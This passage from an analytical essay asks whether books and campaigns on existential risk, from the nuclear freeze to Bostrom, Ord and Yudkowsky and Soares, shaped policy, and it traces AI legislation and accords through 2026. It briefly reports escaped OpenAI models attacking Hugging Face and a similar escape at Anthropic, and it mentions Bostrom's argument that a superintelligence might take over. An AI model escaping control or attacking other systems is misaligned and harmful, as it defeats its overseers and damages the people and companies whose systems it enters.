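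The rhetoric changed faster. In April 1982, Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". After 1983 he began to favour abolishing nuclear weapons. Schell described this turn in a talk summarised in the German Historical Institute's *The Fate of the Earth Revisited*, and said it had surprised freeze campaigners most. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty requiring both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692.

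The campaigners' surprise suggests that they had not persuaded Reagan. In his diary, he gave more credit to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which he said left him "greatly depressed". The treaty also needed the agreement of Gorbachev, who did not depend on American voters. The movement may have made arms control more attractive to Reagan by showing him that voters wanted it, but McKibben made the much larger claim that the movement helped to make nuclear war unthinkable.

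### Bostrom's readers among the founders of AI companies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) needed far fewer readers to have an effect. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would be very hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. The institute distributed most of the first round of funding to 37 projects, including CFAR's workshop for AI students.

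The link between reading the book and providing money is unusually direct here, but Musk was already concerned before he read it. He had invested in DeepMind, a leading AI company, partly to keep an eye on what it was doing. The book may have made him more worried, or given him a respectable academic source for a worry he already had.

Sam Altman also read Bostrom's book. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and praised the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

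Bostrom had warned that a race between developers would tempt them to neglect safety. Two of his most influential readers responded to the danger by starting another competitor. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, too, had been "critical in the decision to start openai", and had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky wants the opposite. The readers accepted the argument about danger but reached their own conclusion about what to do, one that also suited an ambitious investor. This is a strange result if better reasoning about extinction leads to more protection.

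Research funding also grew. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organisation, contributed to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Cremer and Kemp say that philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions working on existential risk, and that the outlook of books such as *Superintelligence* seems to appeal to the main funders. The books probably persuaded some funders and appealed to others who already shared their outlook, but the public had almost nothing to do with this funding.

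### Ord and the language of governments

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, as governments were closing schools and borders because of COVID-19. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Later that year, the United Nations Development Programme included his short essay on existential risks in its annual *Human Development Report*.

In September 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord by name at the UN General Assembly. Johnson compared humanity to a 16-year-old, just old enough to get into serious trouble, which is very close to a comparison in *The Precipice*. Ord's writing had almost certainly reached whoever drafted the speech. But Johnson used the comparison to argue for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, a lower priority for Ord, who had put the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000, a hundredth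 of his figure for AI.

The phrase "existential risk" has also entered official documents. The UN Secretary-General's *Our Common Agenda* (2021) called for an effort to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. Cremer and Kemp cite the Secretary-General's reports as a sign of the field's influence. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the *Pact for the Future*, which opens with a warning about "rising catastrophic and existential risks". Britain's *National AI Strategy* (2021) said the government took seriously the long-term risk of advanced AI whose goals differ from people's.

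It is much harder to show that Ord's book put the words in the pact. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge had been advising officials for years, and a pandemic makes officials more receptive to warnings about catastrophe. Diplomats also use "existential" loosely, to mean very serious. The pact does not require anyone to spend money or pass a law.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the source of the definition in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks every ten years and to prepare a strategy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, produced the first assessment in 2024. The Act does not require the government to take any particular measures in response to the findings.

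### The asteroid survey

Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million per century, near the bottom of his list. Governments have handled this risk better than any other on the list, although there have been hardly any public protests about it.

In 1980 a team of scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then worked out how to search for other asteroids. In 1992 a group that NASA had convened at Congress's request published a plan called Spaceguard, a name it took from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. In July 1994 the fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. Within days, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the largest asteroids that come near the Earth.

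In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across within ten years. By 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact in a given century is about one in 5,000. If the known ones are harmless, the risk comes only from the missing 7%, and the chance falls to about one in 70,000. The survey lowered the estimate by replacing an average rate with knowledge about particular asteroids, which no one can yet do for engineered viruses or AI.

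The asteroid programme was also very cheap. NASA spent about $4 million on it in 2009. Nobody had to give up a profitable product and no company lobbied against it, so the support of a few astronomers and interested members of Congress was enough.

In 2005 Congress gave NASA a more expensive job, finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but didn't provide enough money for it. NASA missed the deadline and has still found fewer than half. Its annual budget for the work reached $20 million in 2012 and had doubled by 2014, after a much smaller asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. In 2022 NASA carried out the first test of a way to deflect an asteroid, crashing a spacecraft into a small one and shortening its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

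So even here, two visible events seem to have helped progress. Unlike with nuclear weapons or AI, the only obstacle was indifference.

### A bestseller in Congress

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a much larger response when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They called for governments everywhere to halt the development of superhuman AI, and put a draft treaty on the book's website. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had received millions of views. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI hadn't expected a profit and regards the book mainly as a warning.

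Critics disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual, while the *Guardian*'s David Shariatmadari thought anyone who cared about the future had a responsibility to read it (both reviews appear in the article of the same name on Kris Yotam's wiki). Its endorsers were unusually varied, and included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; a retired three-star general; the actor Whoopi Goldberg; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. This variety may have helped keep the subject from being tied to one party. But endorsements are weak evidence of agreement. Bernanke called the book a "clearly written and compelling account" of risks that AI "could pose", which stops well short of saying that everyone will die.

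MIRI also said that several members of Congress had told it that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. This is weak evidence, because politicians often praise books to their authors, and MIRI itself thought it was too early to judge the effect with any confidence.

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, is a more definite case. He held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026. In late February he announced that he was working on legislation to keep AI under control, and the announcement cited the book, according to MIRI (2026). But Sherman had already given a speech about the danger of superhuman AI in 2007, 18 years before the book came out, so the book didn't convince him of the danger, though it gave him something useful to point to in a hearing.

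The text he proposed was also much milder than the book. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI companies to stop. Sherman (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June, would have Congress state its opinion that the government should work with those companies on research into preventing AI systems from developing goals of their own. Such a "sense of Congress" has no legal force.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

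ControlAI campaigned in Britain without a bestselling book. Its staff met parliamentarians privately, explained the risk of extinction and asked them to support a public statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, one of its advisers, had briefed more than 70 of them. She wrote that very few were up to date on AI or its risks, which isn't surprising, since legislators have to vote on everything from fisheries to pensions. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, an advocate with similar experience describes persuading a policymaker as a series of stages and says that the typical senior policymaker hasn't reached even the lowest when they first meet.

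ControlAI could see who had changed position because each supporter signed a statement by name. Those signatures are better evidence of influence than an author's report of grateful readers. The campaign, which began with three people, also cost little compared with the $7.1 million MIRI expected to spend on all its work in 2025.

But many of the signatories had no vote in the House of Commons because they sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In July 2024, before most of the briefings, the British government had promised to seek binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but at the end of 2025 it still hadn't introduced a bill. ControlAI had shown that lawmakers will publicly support such rules once somebody explains the issue to them, but it couldn't get ministers to prioritize a law that the United States and the companies might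 resent.

### From concern to policy in 2026

The events of 2026 are the best test so far of whether widespread concern about an existential risk produces policy. On 16 July, the software platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack carried out by escaped OpenAI models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes this and a similar escape at Anthropic. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

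Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September. Coxon wrote in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that executives who spoke moderately in public expressed fear in private. The post received more than 170 million views, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed.

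President Trump called the danger a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. It's a fair question with two possible answers. A company that slows down alone will lose customers to its rivals, so an executive who is sincerely worried should want a rule that binds everyone. Executives might also want such a rule to keep out new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected the second motive. When Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety, Ferguson warned that people could see this as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

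Despite extraordinary public attention, Congress ran out of time to pass an AI safety law before the November elections. On 16 September, with one week of House business left, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance had essentially gone.

The White House moved faster but asked for less. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with Trump, agreeing to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check this monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee at each company review the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that the commitments go little further than what companies had already promised.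 The agreement to meet regularly about safety standards may matter most, if courts treat it as permission to coordinate.

In early December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for having auditors and internal teams, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Deadlines make it much easier to see whether a company has broken a promise, but they don't add a penalty for breaking it. At the end of September, OpenAI had also cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, which was voluntary too but presumably involved some sacrifice.

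Trump's talks with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, have produced less. Their September summit set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but produced no agreement to slow development (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but neither country has yet given up anything the other could verify.

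Amodei made more detailed proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would end up controlling their regulator.

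By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills along these lines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
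| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | The regulator could set them | None directly | None directly |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which is a long time for an industry in which Amodei is arguing about 60-day delays.

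The elections improved the bills' chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In July, by contrast, almost nobody named technology to Gallup as the country's main problem. But the two questions were very different, because the exit poll mentioned AI to voters and combined it with data centres, which many people oppose because of noise and electricity bills.

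Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus among Democrats on what a final law should contain, or on whether it should override state laws.

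Some states already have binding rules. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state legislature passed it in September 2025, three days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale and a year before Coxon resigned.

AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign, to stop all development of the most advanced AI. The nuclear campaign won over much of the public and a majority of the House but didn't achieve a freeze.

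### Who or what moved the politicians

The order of events in 2026 makes AI incidents a more plausible explanation for these proposals in Congress than Coxon's resignation. On 23 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models (Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). On 3 September, six days before Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders's office gave recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason, according to MeriTalk. Two other legislators cited Hugging Face when they announced a bill on AI agents on 9 September, the day of Coxon's post.

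So Coxon can't have prompted the first bills, and the incidents probably did. Coxon also credits the earlier cyberattacks for much of the attention the resignation received. *AI #185* argues that people had already begun to admit openly that AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon led many more to do so. An insider's warning is more persuasive when the public has just seen something that fits it, and when the insider gives up a job to make it.

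Progress in AI is harder to separate from the incidents, since a weaker model couldn't have broken into another company's systems. In his September essay, Amodei cited both the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves, which was becoming realistic because the systems were so capable.

The books probably had less effect on whether politicians acted than on what some of them proposed. Someone who had only read about the Hugging Face attack could reasonably treat it as a computer security problem, and call for an off switch and a duty to report. The Sanders and Casar bill would go much further by banning any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or is capable of destroying humanity, and pausing the development of advanced AI until new safety rules exist. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had helped brief Sanders earlier in the year, had been asking for something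 close to this, and nothing in the attack leads directly to it. The Los Angeles Times reports that several current employees of AI companies also backed the bill, so the idea could have reached Sanders through them too.

The word "superintelligence" has spread more widely than the argument. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that the term already had a meaning. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations.
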